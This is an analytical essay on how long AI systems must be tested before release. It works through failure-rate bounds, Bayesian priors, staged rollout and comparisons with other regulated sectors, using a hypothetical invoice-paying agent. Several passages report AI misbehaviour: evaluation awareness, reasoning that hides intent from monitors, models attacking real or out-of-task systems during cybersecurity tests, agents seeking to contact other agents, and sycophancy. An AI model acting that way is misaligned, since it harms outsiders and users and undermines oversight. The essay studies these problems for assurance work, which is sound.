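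Suppose one invoice agent always pays correctly, and another does the same until it holds more than a year of payment records, then begins to pay strangers. A 150-day test that starts with empty records cannot distinguish them. If the assessor thought before the test that the safe agent was 99 times as likely as the unsafe one, the odds are still 99 to 1 after 3 million flawless tasks.

Testing has a better chance of detecting the failure if it occasionally reaches *B*. If each run has a probability ε of reaching it, Liu shows that the number of runs needed for a given chance of detection grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. By the standard calculation, a 95% chance of reaching *B* at least once takes about 3/ε runs. If one test run in 10 million reaches *B*, the evaluator needs about 30 million runs, even if real users reach it every day.

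Nobody would deliberately build the second agent, and training tends to produce behaviour that carries over from one situation to similar ones. This is a good reason to think that many test results generalise, but it is an assumption about how such systems work and doesn't come from the test results. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the limits of black box evaluations two hypotheticals* makes this point with deliberately unrealistic examples, and asks readers who feel sure that the examples don't apply to current models how they know.

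Behaviour varies with the circumstances of a test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and that results in one format don't predict the size of the gap. A model that does well on multiple-choice questions may do noticeably worse, or better, as part of an agent.

Liu lists the kinds of evidence that could connect a test to real use. The evaluator can test more of the histories that matter, for example by giving the invoice agent a copy of several years' records. The developer can also restrict what the system can do. If the bank refuses every payment to an account that no person has approved, the agent can't make such a payment, whatever its records contain. The claim then depends on the bank's control, which engineers can test separately.

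Trustworthy evidence from sources other than behaviour, such as the model's internal computations, could also help. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which suppressing or strengthening internal signals linked to evaluation awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. Running the same test with and without altering these signals could show roughly how much awareness affects the results. However, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that these methods cannot yet show on their own that a model has no hidden objectives. It accepts that behavioural tests are often adequate for claims with more moderate consequences, such as whether a model shows a particular demographic bias.

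Models' written reasoning may be becoming weaker evidence of intentions that their actions don't reveal. OpenAI, which monitors this reasoning for signs of such intentions, found that when GPT-6 Astra misbehaved, its reasoning contained less incriminating information than its predecessor's. It also found that the model was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning.

### Failures that need time or other agents

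Some harms go undetected only because the tests are too short. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, or the loss of skills from relying on it, builds up over months. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) correctly argues that a fixed set of questions before release can't detect such harms even in principle. But a trial could detect them by following real users for a year, as drug trials do with some patients.

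When failures depend on accumulated memory, it makes more sense to measure exposure in agent-months (one agent working for one month) than in tasks. Suppose each copy of the invoice agent keeps notes, and one copy in 10,000 goes badly wrong each month because of an early mistake in them. After release, 500,000 copies would produce 50 such failures a month. To rule out that rate, the developer needs 30,000 agent-months without a failure. The supervisors can follow 1,000 copies at a time, so the test takes 30 months. With enough staff to follow 30,000 copies, it would take one month. But if the failures start only in an agent's sixth month, the test needs at least six months, however many copies run in parallel.

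Testers can shorten the test if the notes grow with the number of tasks rather than with elapsed time. At ten minutes a task, an agent can do a month's 600 tasks in about four days. Supervisors would still have to check 18 million tasks, and simulation cannot shorten the six weeks a supplier might take to notice a missing payment.

Testing copies in isolation also can't detect failures that arise between agents. OpenAI found that during difficult cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning included speculation about other agents, and about contacting them, in 43% of sampled runs. GPT-6 Astra's did so in under 4%, and the model arguably attempted contact in 0.2%. OpenAI had also noticed communication between agents working for the same user in internal testing, but none of its published measurements cover it.

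A thousand agents tested separately for a day provide a thousand exposures, but the same agents tested in groups of 100 provide only ten. At that rate, the developer would need 300 days to rule out a failure that affects one group in 1,000 each day. The result would apply only to groups arranged the same way. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which proposes reliability certificates for systems with several stages, states that a certificate doesn't apply to a different arrangement or a different mix of tasks.

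### The danger of realistic tests

Testing in the real world would solve several of these problems, but the failures would have real consequences. A test long enough to have a 95% chance of at least one failure will produce three on average, however rare the failure is. If supervisors catch only 60% of failures, the test must be longer to have the same chance of catching one, and it will produce five on average, two of which go unnoticed. That may be acceptable for misdirected invoices but not for attacks on hospitals' computers.

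Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Partly because of such disclosures, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described further unintended actions on real websites, most of which had minimal impact by the company's own account. Anthropic also said in that report that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

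OpenAI imposed strict controls on training and testing after a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It isolated its models more thoroughly and paused work that didn't meet the new rules.

Isolating a test protects outsiders, but it makes the test easier to recognise and its results harder to interpret. The UK's AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult cybersecurity tasks in which other AI models imitated the internet. The model attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the test exaggerates the danger. But AISI points out that models from other developers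 had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting outside their task.

The developer of the invoice agent could compromise by using a real bank account with a low payment limit and a one-day delay before money leaves. The worst possible loss would then be small, and the bank's responses would be genuine. But the agent would never complete a large payment during the test, so the developer would have little evidence about the failures that could cost customers most.

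## How the risks of AI systems differ from those of other regulated sectors

A fault in an AI system can reach far more people in its first week of use than a fault in a medicine, an aircraft or a car. But developers can test AI systems in ways that would be impossible with patients or airliners. Which difference matters more depends partly on whether the system does one narrow job, such as reading chest scans, or almost anything a user asks.

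### How much use happens before anyone can stop it

The invoice-paying agent handles 3 million tasks in its 150-day test and 10 million a day after release, so it exceeds the test's total in about seven hours. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, 3 million messages take less than two minutes.

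New drugs and aircraft enter use gradually, as doctors write prescriptions and airlines take deliveries over years. Trading software is closer to AI because its failures can multiply quickly. On 1 August 2012, while handling 212 customer orders, a system at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The US market regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards to limit such risks.

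For the length of a test, what matters is how many failures will happen before the developer withdraws the system. Let *R* be the number of tasks a day after release, *D* the days until somebody notices the fault, and *W* the days it takes to withdraw the system. The expected number of failures by then is

*p* × *R* × (*D* + *W*).

If the developer will tolerate *N* failures, the rule of three gives the number of failure-free test tasks needed:

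*n* ≈ 3*R*(*D* + *W*)/*N*.

Suppose the developer of the invoice agent can notice a fault and withdraw the agent within four days, and will tolerate 40 failures before then. The test must then cover 3 million tasks, which takes 150 days. If suppliers take six weeks to notice missing payments and withdrawal takes one more day, the test must cover 32 million tasks, which takes more than four years. US regulators weigh similar quantities for medical devices. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the FDA considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely it is to harm a patient, and how many patients are exposed.

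Drugs usually have a small *R* but a very large *D* + *W*. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that, among withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first reported reaction was four years, and the median time from launch to the first withdrawal was ten. The time AI failures take to appear varies much more. A deleted file is obvious at once, while a chatbot's effect on a lonely user may take as long to appear as a drug's side effects. The worst case is a product that spreads quickly but causes harm that is slow to appear, and few older products do both.

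### Faults that every copy shares

Every copy of a model has the same faults, so a single cause can make all of them fail together. Something similar happened on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent out a configuration update for its security software that crashed Windows machines. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines.

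CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why testing missed the fault. One part of the software expected 21 inputs, but another supplied only 20. All 12 automated test cases used a setting that accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read the missing one. A stress test and four earlier releases also failed to reveal the fault. Repeating the same 12 cases would not have exposed it, but adding one that required a specific value for the 21st input would have.

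Aircraft of the same type also share design faults, so aviation engineers look for common causes of failure. Shared faults can make a test much less likely to catch a failure. Suppose that a bank changes the format of its account numbers on one day in 1,000, and the released agent mishandles 10,000 payments that day. The agent still averages ten failures a day, as it would if it failed independently once in a million tasks. But a 150-day test has only a 14% chance of including a day when the format changes, compared with a 95% chance of catching at least one of the independent failures. The test would have to run for 3,000 days to have a 95% chance of including a format change, however many tasks the supervisors checked each day. Testers could find the problem in an afternoon if they thought to change the format themselves.

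Many companies may also build their products on one model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a group's decisions can become worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each member alone. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten. All three refuse only one good applicant in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they share a model that always gives the same answer. To reduce that to one in 1,000, the shared model must wrongly refuse no more than one good applicant in 1,000, so testers need 3,000 failure-free cases instead of 30.

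It is harder to say how far different companies' models share faults. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that the answer depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

### Rare failures that cause most of the harm

An upper bound on how often a system fails does not limit how much its failures cost. Imagine two agents that each fail once in a million tasks. Agent A's failures always cost $1,000. Agent B's failures usually cost $1,000 too, but one in 1,000 costs $1 billion, perhaps because the agent wipes the records of a whole hospital group. At 10 million tasks a day, the expected loss is $10,000 a day for Agent A and about $10 million a day for Agent B.

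Both agents have the same 5% chance of completing 3 million tasks without a failure. That test has only a 0.3% chance of revealing Agent B's billion-dollar failure. Even if a developer had seen 100 of Agent B's failures, there would be a 90% chance that every one had cost $1,000. Ruling out the expensive failure, which occurs once in a billion tasks, would take 3 billion tasks, or 410 years at the supervisors' pace.

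A developer can avoid this problem by capping the loss. If no failure can cost more than *M*, the expected loss per task is at most *p* × *M*. Suppose wrong payments are the agent's only failures and the bank refuses any payment above $10,000. An agent that fails at most once in a million tasks then loses no more than $100,000 a day on average.

The harm from a car crash is naturally limited, since one crash seldom kills more than a few people. The harm from an aircraft failure isn't, so aviation regulators set much stricter limits for the worst failures. Software failures can range from trivial to disastrous, depending on who uses the product. The CrowdStrike update hit less than 1% of Windows machines but caused broad disruption, which Microsoft attributes to the many critical services that CrowdStrike's customers run.

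### People who look for failures

A fraudster will search for invoices that an AI payment agent mishandles, whereas the weather an aircraft meets doesn't depend on the aircraft's weaknesses. Suppose that one invoice wording in a million makes the agent pay a stranger. A fraudster who sends 100,000 automated variations a day will find such a wording after ten days on average, and can then use it repeatedly.

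If attackers account for a share *a* of tasks and succeed with probability *p*ₐ, while ordinary tasks fail with probability *p*₀, the overall failure rate is

(1 − *a*)*p*₀ + *a* × *p*ₐ.

If the fraudster's wording always works and soon appears in one task in 100,000, it causes 100 failures a day, on top of the ten that happen by accident. The 150-day test may have correctly measured the failure rate on honest invoices and still have understated the overall rate by a factor of 11.

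An attacker may need only small changes to a request to make an AI system fail. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that minor changes to the form of harmful requests make leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. The paper proposes a statistical safety certificate for AI, modelled on aviation, but the certificate treats failures as random and explicitly excludes attacks.

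Testing more ordinary tasks measures neither *a* nor *p*ₐ, so the developer needs a separate test in which skilled attackers get a fixed amount of time and money. The result is an amount of effort, such as 1,000 hours without a successful attack. Banks have long faced similar opponents, so their fraud controls are a better model for this part of the problem than drug trials or test flights.

### Broad use without an agreed benchmark

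A drug has approved uses, and a carmaker can restrict an automated car to certain roads. General-purpose AI has no such clear limits. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorts messages into 53 kinds of use and reports that, within six months of signing up, people double the number of distinct tasks they have tried. A developer would need 159 million tasks, or about 22 years at 20,000 a day, to show a failure rate below one in a million for each of the 53 kinds separately.

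The mix of uses also changes. Writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21%, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). If nearly all of a model's failures come from one kind of request, and requests of that kind double as a share of use, the overall failure rate nearly doubles even though the model hasn't changed.

AI systems also have no agreed failure rate to test for. Carmakers can compare their cars with human drivers, and drug companies can compare patients who take a drug with those who take a placebo. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that medicines regulators can also draw on over a century of data about harm. For AI, Levy and Perl find that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in numbers.

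Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that developers may compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. They warn that shifting baselines can let total risk grow unnoticed. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor could be 2.6 times as risky as the original.

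The length of a test can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. Showing that the agent is no worse than clerks who make a harmful mistake once in 10,000 invoices takes a day and a half, compared with 150 days for a rate of one in a million. But matching the clerks may not be good enough, because their mistakes rarely all happen at once, whereas the agent's might.

### What makes AI systems easier to test

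Developers can test thousands of copies of an AI system at once, whereas no aircraft maker could fly 10,000 prototypes. At ten minutes a task, one copy of the invoice agent would need 57 years to complete 3 million tasks, while 10,000 copies would need 50 hours. Someone still has to check the results, but past records can speed up that work considerably too.

Suppose the developer runs the agent on 3 million old invoices, without making real payments, and a computer compares each result with what the clerks paid. If the agent and the clerks disagree on one invoice in 1,000, the supervisors have 3,000 cases to examine, which takes less than four hours. They will miss any mistake that the agent and the clerks both made, and the old invoices won't contain new kinds of fraud. Even so, this check could replace most of a 150-day test.

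When harm takes years to appear, old records can also reduce the follow-up time *L* to almost nothing. A lender can test a scoring model on loans from five years ago and see immediately which borrowers defaulted. Drug companies can't do this with a new drug, because nobody took it five years ago. The lender's records don't show whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted, however, so the test covers only people like those who got loans.

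Exact replay also makes causes easier to identify. RotaShield's investigators couldn't see what would have happened to the same infants without the vaccine, but a developer can rerun an invoice that the agent got wrong with one detail changed. If the agent's answers vary by chance, the developer can run each version a hundred times.

Exposures are also cheap. If each invoice costs ten cents of computing, the developer could run 3 million for about the price of the FAA's 165 test hours in small airplanes. A mistake in a properly isolated simulation hurts nobody, whereas every extra patient in a drug trial takes a risk.

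Finally, a developer can withdraw a hosted model, one that runs on computers it controls, within days. By contrast, Onakpoya and colleagues found that only 9% of the 462 drugs in their review were ever withdrawn worldwide. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it too eager to please, so that it endorsed users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests and a small trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have encountered the fault in those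 four days.

Withdrawing a faulty release quickly doesn't undo the harm it has caused. Ten days after the CrowdStrike failure, about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were running again, but customers had lost the use of their machines in the meantime.

A developer loses this speed once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, because anyone can keep a copy. If people use a published version of the invoice agent for three years, at 10 million tasks a day, and the developer still tolerates only 40 failures, the formula requires 820 million failure-free tasks, or 112 years of supervised testing instead of 150 days. Attackers can also search for weaknesses on their own computers, where the developer can't see or block them. Outside researchers can test a published model for as long as they like, but they may find a fault too late for the developer to recall every copy.

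### Which sector's approach fits which AI system

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, describes researchers as quite optimistic that AI safety rules can build on those for nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. This optimism is easiest to justify for narrow systems. Ziosi and colleagues note that most existing AI standards were written to cover such systems.

Medicine's approach transfers best to a diagnostic classifier, which labels scans as showing a disease or not. The classifier has one defined use, doctors provide a benchmark, and hospitals have old scans from patients whose diagnosis is now certain. Suppose doctors miss 10% of cases of a certain cancer, and the classifier misses 80 of 1,000 archived cases of that cancer. The 95% upper bound on its miss rate is then just under 10%. A computer can run this test in an afternoon. The hospital should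 still follow new patients, because its scanners and patients may differ from those in the archive.

Finance is the best model for an agent with a limited job and access to money, such as the invoice agent. The agent's developer can cap payments, watch for fraud, and promise refunds. These measures reduce the loss from failures that a test of reasonable length would miss.

No sector's approach fits a hosted general-purpose agent well. The safety case that California requires for automated cars comes closest, because it can combine test results with evidence about attackers, payment limits and how quickly the developer can withdraw the model. But an automated car has a far narrower job, and its crash rate can be judged against that of human drivers. Aviation's level of caution is right for a powerful model with published weights, because the developer must deal with the worst failures before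 release. However, aviation's method of multiplying the failure rates of independent parts works only for safeguards that engineers can test separately, and users who hold the weights can remove many of those safeguards.

| Feature | Medicines | Aircraft | Cars | Financial products | AI systems | Effect on the length of an AI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of use after release | Months to years | Years | Months to years | Minutes for trading software, months for many others | Hours or days | Longer, because more failures happen before anyone reacts |
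| Shared faults | Same drug, different bodies | Same design across a type | Same software across a fleet | Same product for all customers | Same model, often across many companies | Longer if testers wait for a common cause, shorter if they can create it |
| Harm from one failure | Usually one patient | Up to hundreds of deaths | Usually a few people | Usually money | Trivial to catastrophic | Much longer for the worst failures unless a cap limits the loss |
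| Attackers | Rare | Rare | Rare | Common | Common | A separate test, measured in effort |
| Delay before harm shows | Often years | Usually short | Usually short | Up to decades | None to years | Longer by *L*, unless old records show the outcome |
| Recall | Slow and uneven | Grounding | Repair or software update | Often possible, with refunds | Days if hosted, impossible for every copy of published weights | Shorter if hosted, far longer if published |
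| Breadth of use | Approved conditions | Set flight limits | Set roads and conditions | A defined service | One task to almost anything | Longer for each kind of use that needs its own bound |
| Benchmark | Placebo or existing treatment | Numerical safety targets | Human crash rate | Existing products or forecast losses | Often available for narrow systems, not agreed for general ones | Impossible to calculate without one |
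| Running tests in parallel | Limited by patients | A few aircraft | A fleet | Limited by customers | Thousands of copies | Shorter, if checking keeps up |
| Replaying the same case | Not possible | Partly, in simulators | Partly, in simulation | Possible for models, with past data | Usually possible | Shorter, especially where the right answer is known |

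## Carrying evidence across versions and stages of release

The rule of three counts only the exposures in the test, but a developer often has other evidence, such as a clean record from an earlier version or good reasons to expect few failures. It can also release the system to a few customers before the rest. Each of these can justify a shorter supervised test. A change to the system can lengthen the test by making some or all of the earlier evidence worthless.

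### How far a clean record predicts the future

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an assessor knows almost nothing else about a program, *t* hours without failure give only an even chance of another *t* hours without failure.

The result follows from the rule of succession, which Laplace introduced in the 18th century. An assessor who begins by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and then sees *n* successes in a row, should give the next trial a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success. If it succeeds, the record is one longer, and the trial after it has a chance of (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3). The chance of *m* further successes is the product

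(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1),

because each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it. When *m* is about as large as *n*, the answer is about one half.

After its 150-day test, the invoice-paying agent therefore has an even chance of completing another 3 million tasks, or about seven hours of use, without a harmful failure. Its chance of a failure-free first day is 23%, and of a failure-free first year about one in 1,200. The agent may still be acceptable, because a developer may tolerate some failures.

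Prior knowledge can improve the forecast, but it has to be strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor can test a system for only a thousand hours but wants to show that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. The assessor must essentially have believed this before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still stood by this message in a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt was whether the simulation and the program that checks the results could be trusted.

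### Starting from a limited belief

Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use prior knowledge without stating more than they know. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify that much detail. When a test finds no failures, the details the assessor invented can largely determine the answer.

For the invoice agent, the calculation starts with a single statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the agent fails at most once in 10 million tasks". Here *θ* is the 90% and *ε* is the one in 10 million. The developer wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit *b* of one in a million.

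Many complete sets of beliefs fit the developer's statement, and the method uses the one under which a clean test is least reassuring. It places the whole 90% at exactly one failure in 10 million, where a good agent is most likely to fail during the test, and the other 10% just above one in a million, where a bad agent is most likely to pass.

Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence after *n* failure-free tasks:

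*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after 830,000 tasks, or 42 days instead of 150. A developer who is only 50% sure at the start needs 164 days, the same as in Wald's sequential test of the same two failure rates. One who is 10% sure needs 286 days.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death. They imagined a company that aims to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers. If the company is 90% sure before road testing that it has succeeded, it needs 69 million miles to show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 476 million if it is 10% sure. The method matches RAND's figure when the company is about 50% sure.

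Under this method, a company that begins 90% sure can also need far more driving than RAND required. This happens when the claim is close to the engineering goal. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the goal. It also happens after failures. To show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, a conventional calculation requires 5 billion miles, and the conservative one requires 79 billion.

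A single failure has a similar effect on the invoice agent. The least favourable assumption is now that a good agent would be nearly perfect. Such an agent would hardly ever fail, so the failure counts heavily against the belief that the agent is good. If no agent of this kind can do better than one failure in a billion tasks, the test lengthens from 42 days to 383, while the ordinary test that allows one failure takes 237. A developer who relies on a strong prior belief is therefore gambling on seeing no failures.

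### Where an AI developer could get such a belief

The savings depend on the 90%, which the developer has to justify with evidence other than the test itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest sources including simulation, the record of similar systems, and checks of a simple safety mechanism that can override the main system.

The record of similar systems looks promising as a source of evidence for AI because released models produce so much data. If eight earlier versions of the invoice agent all met the target, the rule of succession gives the ninth a 90% chance of doing so. Confirming that a version met the target takes 30 million failure-free tasks. A released agent completes that many in three days, although someone has to notice any failures. It is hard to decide whether the ninth version is similar enough to the other eight for this reasoning to apply. Littlewood and Strigini point out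 that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. A model trained on new data by a new method may have little in common with its predecessor.

Simulation helps less with rare failures. OpenAI's replays of past conversations, for example, can't support conclusions about failures as rare as one in 10 million.

A separate safeguard gives the best support. For example, the bank's rule against paying accounts that no person has approved may be simple enough to contain no faults. That possibility also helps because, in the models of Salako and Zhao, an implausibly long run of successes can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence unless the system could be perfect. No one can reasonably claim a high chance of perfection for a large AI model, so assessors have to make that claim about the safeguard, and it covers only the failures that the safeguard prevents.

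### When a change restarts the test

All of this evidence concerns one unchanged system. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, and the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused. This is the argument for restarting the test after every change, but a developer who updates the invoice agent every month would then never finish a 150-day test.

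The main alternative is to give the new version partial credit for the old version's miles. Zhao and colleagues do this by adding a second belief to the calculation, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the company is certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no further miles. If it is 99% sure, the new version needs 19 million, and if it is 80% sure, 170 million.

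The table applies the same formula to an update of the invoice agent after a clean 42-day test.

| How the developer treats the earlier test | Further failure-free testing |
|---|---|
| Discards it and has no prior belief about the new version | 150 days |
| Discards it but is 90% sure that the new version meets the goal | 42 days |
| Keeps it and is 80% sure that the new version is no worse | 110 days |
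| Keeps it and is 95% sure | 46 days |
| Keeps it and is 99% sure | 12 days |
| Keeps it and is certain | None |

Keeping evidence can lead to a longer test than discarding it because the two rows start from different beliefs. In one, the developer is 90% sure that the new version meets the goal. In the other, the developer is 80% sure that it is no worse than the old one, which is a comparison rather than direct knowledge of the new version. In this example, the old record saves time only if the developer is more than about 95% sure that the update did no harm.

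A longer record for the old version doesn't always help either. After 30 million flawless tasks, a developer who is 99% sure about the update would need 81 days of further testing, compared with none after 3 million. Such a long clean run suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, but even that is weak evidence about an update that may have broken something.

Test evidence may also carry over only partly when an unchanged system moves to a new setting. In an automated-vehicle example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting reduced the testing needed in the new one by about 120 scenarios.

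### Plans that approve changes in advance

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve certain future changes to an AI medical device along with the device itself. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes the tests in the plan. A safety-argument template for autonomous systems by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) has a similar structure, with separate claims that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making them is sound.

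Such a plan removes a regulatory delay, but the maker still has to produce evidence about each new version. An update that passes the plan's tests is more likely to be harmless, so it may need less further testing. Suppose one update in five makes the invoice agent worse, and the tests catch 95% of those without rejecting any good ones. An update that passes then has a 98.8% chance of being no worse, which cuts further testing from 110 days to 15.

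The 95% is hard to justify for rare failures, because an update that raises the failure rate from one in 10 million to one in a million would pass almost any short test. The tests are more likely to catch an update that breaks something common or repeats a known mistake, so a plan works best when it permits only narrow changes, such as support for a new invoice format. Replacing the underlying model would be hard to fit into such a plan.

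### Reliability growth

Another approach is to use reliability growth models, which estimate how reliable a program has become from the lengthening gaps between failures as faults are repaired. Littlewood and Strigini show diminishing returns in data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that are harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

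Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, turned this pattern into a worst-case bound. Suppose a program starts with *N* faults, and engineers completely remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at rate *λ* has a chance of about e^(−*λT*) of surviving *T* exposures undetected, so on average it adds *λ*e^(−*λT*) to the remaining failure rate. This amount is small for a fault that rarely causes failures, and also for one that causes them so often that engineers have almost certainly removed it. It is largest when *λ* = 1/*T*, where it equals 1/(e*T*), with e about 2.718. All the faults together therefore leave an average failure rate of at most

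*N*/(e*T*).

With 20 faults and 3 million tasks, the bound is one failure in about 408,000 tasks. Lowering it to one in a million would take 368 days of testing. Unlike a failure-free test, this test continues after each failure, and the developer can calculate the bound before testing begins. But the bound applies to the average rate and doesn't carry 95% confidence. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) later extended the theory to the worst-case chance of running for a further period without failure.

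The theory fits the conventional software around an AI model better than the model itself. A programmer can correct one line of payment code, but retraining a model on one mishandled invoice may change how it handles thousands of others. The number of faults is then not clearly defined, and the assumption of perfect repair no longer holds.

Past improvement is also weak evidence about the latest version. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted growth models to 51 months of records of drivers taking over from Waymo's automated cars, and recommended the models for planning tests. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues explain that such a trend can't show that a car is safe, because reliability can improve on average even though some updates make it worse. A forecast based on the trend won't reveal a bad update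 until the next failure.

### Confidence for the next stage only

In a staged release, the developer offers the system to a growing number of users, and each stage tests the system before the next. On LessWrong, Joey KL proposes gradual deployment as an extra layer of assurance because models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. Companies already use models internally and give some customers early access, but Joey KL sees little sign that they systematically use this as a safety test.

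In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast a staged release can grow. They estimate how likely the next stage is to pass without a mishap, which takes far less evidence than showing that the system is safe for its whole life. A stage without mishaps then justifies a larger one, a process they call confidence bootstrapping.

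Let *P* be the developer's initial confidence that the system is free of the fault in question, and let the next stage be *k* times as large as all past use. If *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past use, the chance of a clean next stage is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(1+*k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*].

Since *x* is unknown, the method uses the value that gives the lowest chance of a clean next stage. For *P* = 90% and *k* = 3, that value is about 0.62, and the chance is 95%.

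| Size of the next stage, compared with all past use | Initial confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 72% |
| Equal | 82% |
| 3 times | 90% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 10 times | 93% |
| 100 times | 95% |

The last row shows that the method is limited, because a developer that wants to expand use a hundredfold in one step must already have almost the level of confidence it hopes to reach.

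### A schedule for the invoice agent

Suppose the agent can destroy a customer's records, which the developer won't tolerate, or send a payment to the wrong account, which the developer can refund and will tolerate up to once in a million tasks. The developer keeps a backup of the records that the agent can't alter. The developer is 90% sure that this simple safeguard makes permanent loss impossible, so each stage can be three times as large as all past use.

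| Stage | Tasks a day | Tasks in the stage | Total tasks so far | Most wrong payments allowed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised test, 50 days | 20,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 |
| Stage 1, 14 days | 214,000 | 3 million | 4 million | 1 |
| Stage 2, 14 days | 857,000 | 12 million | 16 million | 9 |
| Stage 3, 14 days | 3.4 million | 48 million | 64 million | 50 |
| Full use until the next review, 19 days | 10 million | 192 million | 256 million | 229 |

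After each of the three limited stages, clerks take over for four days so that late reports can arrive. The agent reaches full use on day 104, about six weeks earlier than it would after a 150-day supervised test. By then it has completed 64 million tasks, compared with 3 million in the supervised test. If the 192 million tasks that follow are also clean, the developer can wait 77 days before the next review.

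The developer stops the release as soon as wrong payments exceed the number allowed for the stage or a single permanent loss of records occurs. From stage 2 onwards, completing a stage within the allowed number shows with 95% confidence that wrong payments occur less than once in a million tasks. An agent exactly at that rate has less than a 5% chance of reaching full use, while one that fails a tenth as often has about a 94% chance.

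These figures hold only with good monitoring. The developer should choose the early customers at random, because volunteers may have simpler invoices, and should check a random sample of payments instead of relying on complaints. If only 60% of wrong payments are detected, the developer should calculate the allowed numbers as though the agent had done 60% as many tasks. If missing payments take six weeks to notice, each four-day pause must last six weeks instead, and reaching full use takes more than seven months.

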